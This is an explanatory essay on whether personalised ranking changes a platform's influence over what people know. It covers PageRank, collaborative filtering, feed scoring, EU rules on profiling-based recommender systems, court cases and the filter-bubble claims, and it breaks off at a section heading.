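# From organising information to recommending it: does personalisation change a platform's influence on what people know?

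## How a shared index and a personal profile decide what comes first

Personalisation in search engines and online media means using data about a person to choose or order the information they see. The first web search engines did little of this. They gathered pages into one index and returned much the same ordered list to everyone who typed the same words. Social media feeds, video apps and, more recently, AI assistants that remember earlier conversations use a profile, which is a stored or inferred description of the individual user. Both kinds of system decide what comes first, and people rarely read far down a list. Does a profile give a platform a new kind of influence over what people know, or only let it tailor the same influence to each person?

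Two neighbours both type "Wimbledon" into a search engine. One has spent the month looking up tennis scores, and the other has been looking for a flat in south-west London. A shared ranking doesn't depend on who is searching, so it gives them the same list. A personalised ranking uses their past searches, so it can put the tournament first for the tennis fan and estate agents first for the flat-hunter. If they then open a video app, they may be shown entirely different clips.

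Personalisation affects web search less than the example might suggest. According to Google's help page *How Search works with your activity*, most searches return the same results to anyone who enters the same query from the same location. Results also vary for reasons unrelated to the searcher. Google constantly adds new pages to its index and rolls out ranking changes to its data centres gradually, so searching a few minutes later or through a different data centre can change the results.

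### The shared index

A search engine answers a query by searching a copy of the web that it made beforehand. Google divides the work into crawling, indexing and serving. Its crawlers, programs that fetch pages automatically, download a page, extract its links and follow them to pages they have not yet visited. Indexing software then analyses the text and stores the results in a very large database. In serving, the step the user notices, the engine matches a query against that database and ranks the matches.

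*The anatomy of a large-scale hypertextual web search engine* (Brin and Page, 2012), a reprint of the 1998 paper by Google's founders, describes how their prototype indexed 24 million pages. An indexer turned each page into a set of "hits", one for every occurrence of a word, recording its position, rough font size and capitalisation. A sorter then rearranged these records by word to produce an inverted index, which lists every document that contains a given word, much as the index at the back of a book lists pages. For a two-word query, the engine merges two such lists.

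Tens of thousands of pages may match a query, but Brin and Page observed that people look at only the first few tens of results. Their engine ranked pages by combining where the query's words appeared on the page, how close together they were, the wording of links to the page, and a measure of the page's importance called PageRank.

PageRank treats a link as something like a citation. A link counts for more if it comes from an important page, and for less if that page also links to many others. For a page A, with pages T₁ to Tₙ linking to it,

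PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ)]

where C(T) is the number of links going out of page T and d is a constant, usually 0.85. In words: every page receives a small fixed amount, plus 85 per cent of whatever its linking pages pass on, and each of those pages splits its own score equally among its links. Since every score depends on other scores, the computer starts from a guess and repeats the calculation until the numbers settle. Brin and Page offered a picture to go with it, a "random surfer" who keeps clicking on links, now and then gets bored, and starts again on a random page. A page's PageRank reflects how often the surfer lands there. (They wrote that the scores sum to one. As printed, the formula makes them sum to the number of pages; dividing the first term by that number repairs it. The chance of boredom is also 1 − d, not d as their text has it.)

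In an example with three pages, A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links back to A. The scores settle at about 1.19 for C, 1.16 for A and 0.64 for B. C ranks first because it has two incoming links. A comes close with only one because that link is from C, which has the highest score and doesn't split it among other pages.

This calculation doesn't depend on who is searching. Brin and Page already pointed out that the ranking could be personalised by giving the fixed amount to one page, or a few, instead of spreading it over all of them. Suppose A is a user's home page and the bored surfer always restarts there. The scores become 1.36 for A, 1.07 for C and 0.58 for B, so A overtakes C even though the links are the same.

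A shared ranking can still favour some interests over others. Brin and Page warned that a search engine could add a small factor to results from "friendly" companies and subtract one from competitors' results, and that outsiders would find this very hard to detect. Everyone who typed the same query would see the same biased results.

### The personal profile

Profile-based systems begin with a log of behaviour. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan estimated that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, with videos averaging 20 seconds and half of them skipped, leaves records on more than half a million videos. Age, gender and place help when a user has just joined, but behaviour soon outweighs them and can also stand in for them. When some Netflix users complained that the company was matching film thumbnails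 to their race, Netflix replied that it did not ask for race. Narayanan saw no contradiction, because a system can approximate race from viewing history alone.

A log only covers what a user has already done, so the system has to guess about items the user has never seen. The classic method is collaborative filtering, which uses other people's reactions to predict one person's. In *GroupLens*, Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues (1994) described an early version they built for Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion boards. Readers scored articles from 1 to 5. To predict how much a reader would like a new article, the software used the article's scores from readers who had scored past articles similarly. It could not make predictions until people had rated articles. Resnick and colleagues contrasted this with David Maltz's system, which pooled all ratings into a single score per article. Maltz's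 system was easier to scale up but could not allow for differences in taste.

GroupLens asked for ratings. Most social platforms now rely on what users do anyway, and they rank by predicted engagement: the chance that this user will click, watch, like, reply or share. Narayanan reduced the common logic to the question of how similar users have engaged with similar posts. For Facebook's 2018 ranking he reconstructed a formula from company statements and leaked documents:

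score(user, post) = affinity(user, poster) × Σ [P(interaction) × weight(interaction)]

Affinity is an estimate of how much the user wants to see updates from that poster. P is the predicted probability that the user will like, reshare or comment on the post, and the sum runs over all such interactions. The probabilities come from a model trained on behaviour, while Facebook's staff chose the weights, which are the same for everyone. In 2018 a reshare counted 30 times as much as a like; in 2020 Facebook cut that to 1.5 times. Suppose a user has a 20 per cent chance of liking post X and a 1 per cent chance of resharing it, against 5 and 3 per cent for post Y, with equal affinity for both posters. Under the old weights Y ranks first, with a score of 0.95 to X's 0.50. Under the new ones X ranks first, with about 0.22 to Y's 0.10. The user's profile is the same in both cases, so a personalised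 ranking still depends partly on choices the company makes for all its users.

Scoring every post for every user would take far too long. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University, found that all the platforms it compared work in the same three stages. They first select candidates, then score them, and finally assemble a feed, adding advertisements and spreading out posts from the same author. One example is X, formerly Twitter, which released part of its code on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). xAI's *x algorithm* documents that the "For You" feed draws candidates both from accounts the user follows and from the platform at large, and ranks them together by a weighted mix of predicted interactions. Outsiders cannot rebuild the feed from this code because X released neither the training data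 nor the final model, as Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* noted.

These predictions are weaker than the reputation of "the algorithm" suggests. By Narayanan's figures, users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1 per cent of the posts the system recommends, and users on TikTok with a little over 5 per cent. He thinks the systems are accurate mainly in the aggregate, at predicting what large audiences or particular niches will respond to.

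### One more term in the score

The contrast comes down to what goes into the score that decides an item's place:

- shared ranking: *s*(item, query)
- personalised ranking: *s*(item, query, user)

Nobody types a query in a feed, so what comes first depends mostly on the user's profile. Narayanan stressed that this gives a platform almost complete control over what it recommends, whereas the search term constrains what a search engine can return.

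A query and a profile can even be the same kind of object. Hans Peter Luhn's *A Business Intelligence System*, published in IBM's research journal in October 1958, proposed a machine that would reduce each incoming document to a pattern of its characteristic words and compare it with a stored pattern of each recipient's interests. If the two matched closely enough, the machine would send the title to the recipient's desk. If the recipient then ordered the full document, the machine would add its pattern to the profile. As patterns aged, the machine would require a closer match, so that old interests faded. For an ordinary search, the same device would compare documents with the query's pattern instead of the profile.

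The query and the user are sometimes hard to separate. A search for bicycle repair shops gives different results in Paris and in Hong Kong, but everyone in Paris gets the Paris results, so location can reasonably count as part of the query. Recent searches are harder to classify, because they are clearly data about the user, but Google treats them as context and uses them even when the user has turned personalisation off. When Google does consider results personalised, a "Try without" link at the foot of the page shows them without personalisation, and the two lists sometimes look the same.

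### Two readers, six articles

An invented example shows the effect of the extra term. Ruth and Omar both search for "news today", and six articles match. Each article has a common score, which might come from links or from editors' judgement. To get the personal score, the system multiplies the common score by an interest weight that it has inferred from the person's past clicks. Ruth's weights are 1.0 for politics, 0.5 for health and 0.2 for sport. Omar's are 1.0 for sport, 0.5 for health and 0.2 for politics.

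| Article | Common score | Ruth's score | Omar's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget vote (politics) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Cup final (sport) | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Flu vaccine (health) | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Mayor resigns (politics) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Marathon route (sport) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sleep study (health) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Suppose Ruth and Omar each read the top three items. Under the common score, both read about the budget, the cup final and the vaccine. Under their personal scores, Ruth reads about the budget, the mayor and the vaccine, while Omar reads about the cup final, the marathon and the vaccine.

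Individual diversity is the variety of items one person sees. It falls from three topics to two for each reader. Aggregate diversity is the variety of items all users see between them. It rises from three distinct articles to five. The number of articles the two readers could discuss with each other falls from three to one.

Small changes to the numbers undo this pattern. If Omar had Ruth's profile, both would get her list, so each would see two topics and together they would still see only three articles. If the mayor's resignation had a common score of 0.85, the shared list would cover only two topics, and personalisation would not reduce either reader's individual diversity. The pattern also depends on counting articles. If topics are counted instead, aggregate diversity in the original case is three under both rankings.

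Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 articles in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* and distinguished these levels for much the same reason. They added a third, the variety of people who consume a given item. Their definitions cover both what a system shows people and what those people buy or read, which can differ because people don't have to click on what they are shown.

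### Choosing for oneself and having a system choose

People tailored their information long before software did, by subscribing to one newspaper and not another. Zuiderveen Borgesius, Trilling and colleagues (2016), in *Should we worry about filter bubbles?*, therefore distinguished self-selected personalisation, in which people choose what they receive, from pre-selected personalisation, in which algorithms tailor it without the user deliberately choosing it. The writer Eli Pariser's term "filter bubble" describes how the pre-selected kind narrows what a person gets to see.

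A chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first, is already individual, though critics of ranked feeds often present it as the neutral alternative. It doesn't predict engagement, but two users who follow no account in common may see no post in common. Users also see strangers' posts when the accounts they follow repost them, and Narayanan notes that this network of reposting is what most people mean by a chronological feed. An experiment that moves users from a ranked feed to a chronological one therefore removes the platform's predictions but keeps each user's choice of accounts, so users still don't all see the same list.

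In practice, systems combine the two kinds. Luhn's recipients first described their own interests, and the machine then revised the description based on what they ordered. On X, users choose which accounts to follow, but the ranking model determines how high those accounts' posts appear. Ranking therefore has a real influence on what users see, even in a feed that contains only accounts they follow. Instagram reported that in 2016, before it introduced its ranking algorithm, users missed 70 per cent of the posts in their feeds.

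### From interest profiles to assistants with memory

Profiles are older than the web. Librarians and engineers developed Luhn's idea into services for the "selective dissemination of information", and *The Development of SDI Services* (East, 1968) traced the growth of these services at IBM and elsewhere back to the 1958 paper. *Selective dissemination of new scientific information* (Luhn, 1961) described a version in which participants received abstracts on cards and signalled relevance by returning or keeping the card. Amazon brought collaborative filtering to a mass public in the late 1990s. Google introduced personalised search in the mid-2000s, at first only for signed-in users who had switched on their search history, as its engineers recalled in a blog post quoted in Digital Strategy Consulting's *Google expands personalised search to non-account holders* (2009). Search Engine Watch's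 *Google Enables Personalizes Search for Signed-Out Users* (2009) dates the extension to everyone else to 4 December 2009. From then on, a browser cookie linked up to 180 days of searches and clicks, and users who did not want this had to opt out, as eWeek's *Google Opens Personalized Results to All* reported. The effect was strongest for borderline results. Search Engine Land's *Google Now Personalizes Everyone’s Search Results* explained that a site just short of the first page could now move onto it for people with a suitable history. Facebook was ranking its feed by a hand-written formula in 2010, and Twitter added a ranked feed in 2016. In the same year the Chinese company ByteDance launched TikTok, whose main feed needs no list of followed accounts. ByteDance had been trying this concept in other products since 2012. Assistants with memory are the newest step. In an example from Google's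 *Manage Personalized Recommendations in Search services*, an AI answer uses tennis to explain physics to someone who often searches for tennis. Google has a related feature called Personal Intelligence. Here the system writes the text as well as choosing what goes into it, so two people can get different answers based on the same pages.

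## Is profiling people a different kind of work from organising a collection?

Luhn's machine of 1958 could compare a document with a reader's query or with a reader's stored profile, using the same device for both. One view, in keeping with this design, is that a profile is a longer-lasting query, and personalised ranking is ordinary library work done with more knowledge of the reader. Another is that a company that keeps records on people has taken on a second job besides organising a collection, however it uses the records. Computer scientists gave the classic statement of the first view, and media critics gave that of the second.

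### Two sides of one coin

In the early 1990s, engineers were building "information filtering" systems, which sorted incoming email and news according to people's lasting interests. In *Information filtering and information retrieval*, Belkin and Croft (1992) compared filtering with information retrieval, the older field behind search engines, and found five apparent differences.

| | Retrieval | Filtering |
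|---|---|---|
| Use | one question, asked once | repeated use, for a long-term interest |
| What stands for the person | a query, which researchers know to be imperfect | a profile, which designers assume can be correct |
| Main task | collecting and organising texts | distributing texts to people |
| Material | a fairly static database | a stream of new texts |
| Feedback | within one search session | over many sessions |

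Most of these differences shrink when we compare what the systems calculate. In Belkin and Croft's model, a retrieval system estimates P(I | object), the probability that a particular document satisfies a person's information need, I. A search engine estimates this for one need across many documents, while a filter takes each document as it arrives and estimates it across many people.

Suppose a new article has a 0.6 chance of satisfying Ruth's interests and a 0.3 chance of satisfying Omar's. If wrongly sending an article is as bad as wrongly withholding it, the filter should send it to anyone it has more than a 0.5 chance of satisfying, so Ruth gets it and Omar doesn't. If the system saves up a day's articles and ranks them for each reader, filtering becomes "a minor variation of retrieval". The stream of new articles affects when the system has to decide. A reader's long-term interest gives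 the system more examples to learn from, which makes the same probabilities easier to estimate.

The contrast between organising and distributing is also weak. The selective dissemination services that grew out of Luhn's work did both, and Belkin and Croft counted them among the original functions of retrieval systems.

Belkin and Croft remarked that nobody observes an information need, because it is "inside peoples' heads". If so, a query and a profile are both evidence about something hidden, and it seems optimistic to assume that a profile can be correct. They concluded that filtering and retrieval differ little at an abstract level, since both are meant to get information to people who need it, and most of filtering's problems are special cases of retrieval's.

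Relevance had always depended on the user. Belkin and Croft cited a standard definition of retrieval as leading users to the documents that best meet their own needs. Librarians had worked that way for much longer. In 1876 Samuel Green, who ran the public library in Worcester, Massachusetts, urged his colleagues to talk with readers and help each one find suitable books.

A search engine that has only the words of a query can't tailor its results to the person searching. Rieder (2009), in *Democratizing Search?*, described web search as "one size fits all", with users left to supply the context in extra search terms. Someone who typed a book's title had to add whether she wanted to buy the book or read a summary. Her browsing history can supply that context. If she has spent the past hour on shopping sites, the engine might put bookshops first.

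All this is persuasive about matching, but it depends on the shared purpose of meeting people's needs. A feed that ranks by predicted engagement estimates the chance that Ruth will click on a post, which isn't the chance that the post meets a need of hers, even if the two often go together. Belkin and Croft did foresee that filtering would serve people looking for entertainment at home, whose motivation designers couldn't take for granted. They also noted that it raised privacy problems to which retrieval research had paid almost no attention. They treated both as differences of context, but for the two-job view they are the main point.

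### The second index

Felix Stalder and Christine Mayer argued for that view in their essay *The Second Index* (2009). They start from the premise that nobody can organise information without some model of the world. Melvil Dewey's library classification, for instance, put all religions other than Christianity under a single number, 290. Web users across the world would never agree on one such scheme, so search engines gave up on fixed categories and ranked pages by the links between them. But links record the judgement of people who publish and contain nothing about the person searching.

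Stalder and Mayer saw two pressures on a search company to fill this gap. Users want results that suit their purposes, and advertisers, who fund the company, want to reach particular people. The company therefore compiles a second index, of its users. It makes the first index from public material that other people wrote, and the second from private records that it creates itself.

They sorted the data Google was collecting in 2009 into three layers. The first described what a person wants to know, based on searches, clicks and reading. The second described the person's social life, based on email, contacts and calendars. The third described the person as a body in a physical place, based on phone location and a service for storing medical records.

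Once a company has such an index, it can sort people into groups and treat each group differently, which the sociologist David Lyon calls social sorting. To do this, it doesn't need to know anyone's name, only which group a person resembles. Stalder and Mayer therefore thought that Google's promise to anonymise old search logs missed the point, because removing names makes it harder to track an individual but doesn't prevent the sorting.

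They also argued that such a profile is bound to be lopsided, with too much detail on whatever leaves a digital trace and nothing on the rest. In December 2007 Google Reader, a tool for following websites, began sharing users' recommended items with everyone in their Gmail chat contacts. The designers had assumed that contacts are friends. One user pointed out that his contacts included family and people he knew through business and school.

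Stalder and Mayer saw benefits as well as harms in personalisation. Ranking by links favours whatever is already popular, while a profile can raise an obscure source for the few people who care about it. They had no inside knowledge of what Google did with its records. Their essay establishes that the company profiles people on a large scale, but not how much those profiles change anyone's results. Google says most searches still return the same results to everyone in the same place.

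Belkin and Croft saw matching a new article against thousands of profiles as a question of efficiency. They suggested building inverted lists of the terms in the profiles, much as a search engine does for the words in documents.

### Describing a page and describing a person

Profiling describes a person, mostly from records of what they did for other reasons, while indexing describes something its author chose to publish. The difference is only partial, because a search query also describes a person, if only for a moment. But the searcher writes the query herself and knows what it contains, whereas the system infers the profile.

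Whether a platform describes pages or people affects who can check the description. Anyone can open a web page and see whether it contains the word the search engine filed it under. Its rank is harder to check, as Brin and Page acknowledged when they warned that search engines could secretly favour friendly companies. Nobody outside the company can check a profile in this way, which may be a harm in itself. The person it describes is the best judge of whether it is true, but she rarely sees all of it.

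The two kinds of work also differ in what counts as a mistake. Retrieval researchers measure precision, the share of returned documents that are relevant, and recall, the share of all relevant documents that the system returned. If a library holds 20 relevant papers and a search returns ten papers, eight of them relevant, precision is 80 per cent and recall is 40 per cent. Somebody has to judge relevance, so even these measures involve a user. But a profile can predict well and still be false. A woman who spends a month reading about leukaemia for a sick friend will probably click on the next article about it, and if the system has classified her as a patient, her click will appear to confirm that.

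People react to how they are profiled, and the owners of documents also react a great deal to how their documents are ranked. Rieder pointed to search engine optimisation, link campaigns and ordinary marketing, all of which let companies with money improve their position. Even when nobody tries to influence the ranking, a site that ranks well gets noticed, attracts more links and then ranks better still.

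Profiles have a similar loop. Suppose Omar usually opens whatever comes first. If his profile leans slightly towards sport, sport appears at the top, he clicks on it, and the lean grows, even if he would have preferred politics. Site owners compete for position in a list that their rivals can also see, whereas Omar's loop runs for him alone, and he has no particular reason to notice it. Since both tasks involve reactions, authorship and checking are better ways to tell them apart.

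### Four hard cases

The searcher's city can count as part of the query, as with the bicycle repair shops in Paris. A phone's location over several months can suggest where its owner works, whom she visits and whether she is ill. Both cases involve the same kind of data, but in the second the system uses it to draw conclusions about her.

A search engine can learn from millions of past searches that people who type "wimbeldon" mean "Wimbledon". It learns this from records of human behaviour, but it has learned a fact about spelling, and it makes the same correction for everyone. Someone who types "chese", however, might mean either cheese or chess. If the engine picks chess because this user often looks up chess openings, it is using a profile of that user.

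Collaborative filtering predicts one person's reactions from other people's, and it is the hardest case for the idea of two separate indexes, one of people and one of the collection. Suppose a table has a row for each reader and a column for each article, showing who liked what. Comparing rows describes people by finding readers with similar tastes, while comparing columns describes the collection by finding articles that appeal to the same readers. A shop can use the columns to show the same teapot to everyone who looks at a kettle, without knowing anything about them. If it picks the teapot because of what a visitor bought last year, it is using her row. That row means little without the others, so correcting her own record wouldn't fully correct the shop's expectations of her.

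A popularity list, such as a bestseller list, is compiled entirely from data on people's behaviour and doesn't describe any individual. It can reinforce itself, since people buy what is on it, but every visitor sees the same ranking.

The test in each of these cases is whether one person's result depends on a stored or inferred description of that person, regardless of where the data came from. Belkin and Croft were right that matching is the same work whether it starts from a query or a profile, but Stalder and Mayer were also right that compiling the profile is a further task, with its own mistakes and its own difficulties in checking. The difference between using a query and using a profile is a matter of degree, since a system can draw on a single query, an hour of recent searches or years of records.

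### The line in European law

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, uses the term "recommender system" for any automated system that a platform uses to present content in a certain order or prominence. This can include search results. To that extent, the Act treats all ranking as one kind of work, but it sets a special rule for ranking based on profiling, a term it takes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

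Under the GDPR, profiling means automated processing that uses personal data "to evaluate certain personal aspects" of someone, in particular to analyse or predict things like their interests, behaviour or movements. A system that uses personal data without evaluating the person is not profiling them.

In draft guidelines, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, applied this definition to ranking (EDPB, 2025). A shop that puts its bestsellers first is not processing personal data to make that recommendation. A system that analyses behaviour to predict what someone will like, as collaborative filtering does, is profiling. So is a company that infers a person's religion from visits to places of worship. For sensitive matters such as religion or health, legal protection doesn't depend on whether the inference is correct, so it would also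 cover the woman wrongly listed as a leukaemia patient.

Article 27 of the DSA requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms of service. A platform that offers several options must let users switch between them at any time, from the place where the recommendations appear. Article 38 applies only to the largest platforms and search engines, which Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, defines as those that a tenth of the EU's population visits each month. For each recommender system, they must offer at least one option that is not based on profiling.

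Under the EDPB's final *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), published in September 2026, platforms should present the options equally, without nudging people towards profiling, and respect the choice they make. This applies to data collection as well as the order of posts, so a platform should stop collecting data to profile a user while she has the unprofiled option switched on. Otherwise, a company could show her an unprofiled feed and quietly keep her entry in the second index up to date.

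The European Data Protection Board received 33 responses to its draft, 18 of them from companies and business associations. According to its consultation report (EDPB, 2026), some respondents wanted more recognition of the benefits of profiling, while civil society groups stressed the risks of large-scale personalisation. The board added a statement that not all recommender systems pose risks, and kept the rule against profiling people who have chosen the option without profiling.

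### Enforcement by late 2026

The clearest test of these articles has come from a private lawsuit in the Netherlands, where the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta over Facebook and Instagram. DLA Piper's *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025) reported that on 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the unprofiled option easy to reach for each type of content. Meta also had to stop switching users back to the profiled feed when they moved around the apps or reopened them. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), the court regarded that resetting as a "dark pattern", a manipulative design that Article 25 forbids.

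An appeal court upheld the order on 10 March 2026 and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, as MLex's *Meta faces higher penalty cap in Dutch ruling over non-profiled feeds* (2026) reported. This second ruling adds less legal authority than it seems to, because Meta dropped its objections on the substance one working day before the hearing, according to *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom* from EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. That left the judges mainly with procedural questions, such as whether the case was urgent and whether the deadline was too short.

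Bits of Freedom spent months testing the apps. In *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026), the group wrote that at least 4 per cent of users still had the old interface two months after many others had received the changes. By late August it believed that Meta was complying with all the orders, though Meta had taken the case to the highest court. Peers notes that EU case law has yet to clarify whether private parties can enforce the DSA against platforms.

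Dutch users now have the alternative of a chronological feed of the accounts they follow. The list of those accounts is itself personal data, so the remedy still allows personalisation that users choose themselves.

The European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, has also taken another approach to the effects of profiling. In July 2026 it issued a preliminary finding that design features of Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive use. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) lists personalised recommendation among these features, alongside infinite scrolling, autoplay and notifications. On 6 November the Commission issued a preliminary finding on TikTok. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which more interaction with one kind of video brings more of the same, including videos about sadness or body image.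 The finding concerns how TikTok assessed and reduced this risk, so offering an unprofiled option elsewhere in the app wouldn't necessarily resolve it.

Both findings are provisional. A final decision against a company can bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover. But *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, 2026) describes this as the fifth preliminary finding against TikTok, with no far-reaching consequences so far.

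Peers reports that in August 2026 the Commission added an AI assistant, ChatGPT, to its list of very large search engines. Such services have four months from designation to comply, so ChatGPT's deadline is in December. Article 38 is easy to apply to a list of links, but it is less clear what it requires of an assistant that writes one answer and may draw on its memory of the user. This is because the Act defines recommender systems by the order and prominence of content.

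### Whose choice is a feed?

American courts have reached the same distinction by asking whether a personalised feed is the platform's own speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how large platforms moderate posts. The majority wrote that a platform expresses itself when it selects and orders posts by its own content standards, and that the First Amendment protects this. In a footnote, it said it was not addressing feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online". The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts. Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a separate opinion that the answer might differ for an algorithm that gives users more of what they seem to like.

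Perhaps few feeds fit that description exactly. Facebook's 2018 formula responded to users' behaviour, but the company's staff decided how much weight each kind of response should have. It is debatable whether these weights are an editorial standard, since they concern what people do with a post rather than what it is about.

Weeks later the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided *Anderson v. TikTok*. A ten-year-old girl had died after TikTok's feed showed her a video of a dangerous "challenge", and her mother sued. TikTok relied on Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for content that other people post. The court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not protect it. It noted that the outcome might have been different if the girl had found the video through TikTok's search function. In February 2025 another appeals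 court, the Fourth Circuit, took the opposite view in *M.P. v. Meta*, holding that sorting posts by algorithm is an ordinary part of publishing and that Section 230 still applied.

These cases put platforms in an awkward position. A company stresses the choices it makes in its feed when it claims First Amendment protection, but stresses that the content comes from other people when it claims immunity under Section 230.

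The Third Circuit also based its distinction on whether the person had requested anything, whereas the distinction in EU law depends on whether the system evaluates the person.

| | Does the system evaluate this person? | Did this person ask? |
|---|---|---|
| Search with the same results for everyone | no | yes |
| Personalised search | yes | yes |
| Bestseller list on a home page | no | no |
| Personalised feed | yes | no |

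The EU's definition of profiling and the Third Circuit's reasoning both place a personalised feed on the regulated side of the line, and both leave out search that isn't personalised. They differ most on personalised search. Under the EU's definition it is profiling, and the largest search engines must let users opt out of it. Under the Third Circuit's reasoning, a user's typed query may be enough to make the engine a mere store of other people's content, however much data it holds about them.

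## Five ways personal selection could change a platform's influence

A court can decide whether a personalised feed is the platform's own speech without finding out how the feed affects its readers. Critics of personalisation have made predictions about those effects. The best known come from Eli Pariser, an American political campaigner whose book *The Filter Bubble* (2011) grouped several under one name. They are easier to test separately, because someone could accept one and reject the rest.

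| Claim | What it predicts | What a test has to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence | People who ask the same thing get different answers | Different people's results for the same request at the same time |
| Narrowing | One person's range of information shrinks over time | That person's range early and late, with and without a profile |
| Common tilt | Every feed leans towards the same sort of content, even if no two feeds share an item | The kind of content that different ranking objectives favour |
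| Changed supply | Producers adapt to personal ranking, which also affects people who don't use it | What producers make with and without personal ranking |
| Lost checkability | People can't see what others saw, so errors are harder to notice and beliefs harder to justify | How often people catch errors in shared and in personal results |

### Divergence

In The Marginalian's *The Filter Bubble* (2011), Pariser said he had assumed Google gave everyone the same "authoritative" results until he read its announcement that it was personalising search for everyone. He and a friend then compared their results and found them almost entirely different.

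His most famous example dates from the spring of 2010, during the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. *Justified Belief in a Digital Age* (Miller and Record, 2013) quotes his account of asking two friends to search for "BP". One got news, including links about the spill. The other got investment information, and her first page mentioned the spill only in an advertisement from BP.

Both friends were educated, white, left-leaning women in the north-eastern United States. Pariser wanted to show that even similar people get different results, but the friends' similarity makes it hard to say what in their profiles could have caused the difference. Google's results also vary between data centres, and two searches can't rule that out as the cause. The story is an example of two people getting different results, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

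Divergence can also be harmless, as with the tennis fan and the flat-hunter who both typed "Wimbledon" but were asking different questions. The BP case is more troubling because an investor would presumably want to know about the spill too.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a broader worry in his book *Republic.com* (2001), before Google introduced personalised search. He described a "Daily Me", a news service that contains only what its reader has chosen. In his view, democracy needs people to come across material they would not have chosen, and it needs most citizens to share some experiences. Newspapers and broadcasters used to provide both. Harvard Magazine's *The Internet* quotes him as calling them "great general-interest intermediaries". He feared that without them, citizens would have less common ground for making decisions together.

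Sunstein was mainly concerned with personalisation that users choose for themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Search Engines and Ethics*, the writer Evgeny Morozov later pointed out that search companies were already silently doing the customising for their users.

Two sociologists thought that Sunstein exaggerated. Jacobs, in *Different Media*, noted that Yahoo, AOL and MSN each reached more than 45 per cent of the internet audience in March 2001. He argued that these sites, which mixed news and services, worked much like the general-interest media whose decline Sunstein feared. His argument is weaker now, because a platform can reach a far larger audience and show each person a different front page. Schudson, in *Shaking Hands*, argued that common experience also comes from everyday life, and that this was not diminishing. This is still true of much of what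 neighbours have in common, but people learn little about a distant war or a national budget from everyday life.

### Narrowing

Pariser, a liberal, had deliberately befriended conservatives on Facebook. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *The Filter Bubble*, he recalled logging on one day and realising that he hadn't seen their posts for a long time. By his account, Facebook had detected that he mostly clicked on progressive links and cat videos. He called the general effect "invisible autopropaganda", because people absorb their own ideas.

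This could happen even to someone whose tastes never change. Suppose Omar clicks on 12 per cent of the sports items he sees and 8 per cent of the political ones. His feed starts with equal amounts of each, and every day the system sets the new mix in proportion to the previous day's clicks. On the second day sport makes up 60 per cent of the feed, which matches his tastes. But he now sees more sport, so he clicks on more of it, and its share rises to 69 per cent on the third day. The ratio of sport to politics grows by half each day. After ten updates sport fills 98 per cent of the feed.

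The mix narrows in this example because the system counts Omar's clicks without adjusting for how many items of each kind it showed him. If it divided his clicks by the number of items shown, the mix would stay at 60 to 40. A designer could also reserve some space for items outside the profile, or Omar might get tired of sport. Learning from behaviour can therefore narrow what a platform shows someone, but it does not always do so.

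Facebook answered the criticism with its own study, which its researcher Eytan Bakshy presented in 2012. He found that people were more likely to consume and share information from close contacts, but got the vast majority of their information from distant ones, who were also more likely to pass on something new. This undermines the idea that people hear only from a closed circle of friends. It doesn't fully answer Pariser's criticism, because a link can be new to readers and still agree with their politics.

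People also narrow their own reading, for example by unfollowing a relative or cancelling a newspaper. A shrinking range of reading therefore supports the claim that personalisation narrows what people see only if the range shrinks more when the platform uses their profile than when it doesn't.

### Common tilt

Pariser told WNYC that Facebook was shaping people's view of the world through "one very narrow variable", the like. He was struck by Mark Zuckerberg's remark that a squirrel dying in someone's front yard may be more relevant to their interests at that moment than people dying in Africa. If a feed followed that principle, a thousand users might each read about a different squirrel, and none of them about the deaths in Africa. A researcher who counted the items their feeds had in common would find none, and would miss that every feed put a nearby event ahead of those deaths.

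In another example, Pariser told The Marginalian that Netflix would rather recommend a film that a user will rate four stars than one with an even chance of five stars or one. He blamed a formula called root mean squared error, which measures how far predicted ratings fall from real ones. A system that minimises this error predicts the average rating, which is three for the risky film, so the safe film ranks higher. Users would get different films, but all of them would get safe choices.

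This kind of tilt can occur without profiles. A newspaper that ordered its home page by total clicks would lean towards gossip for all its readers, and tabloids chased attention long before feeds existed. Profiles might strengthen the tilt, since a tabloid editor has to find one story that will hold a million readers, while a feed can show each reader a different one. But a study that compares engagement ranking with a chronological feed changes both the objective and the use of a profile. Researchers would have to vary them separately to find out which one matters.

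Pariser suggested that Facebook add an "Important" button beside "Like" and rank posts by a mix of the two. His interviewer, Brooke Gladstone, objected that he was asking Facebook to engineer people's view of the world. He replied that Facebook already did this. He was right that every ranking favours something, since even a chronological feed favours people who post often. Her objection still applies to his remedy, because someone would have to decide how much weight each button gets.

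### Changed supply

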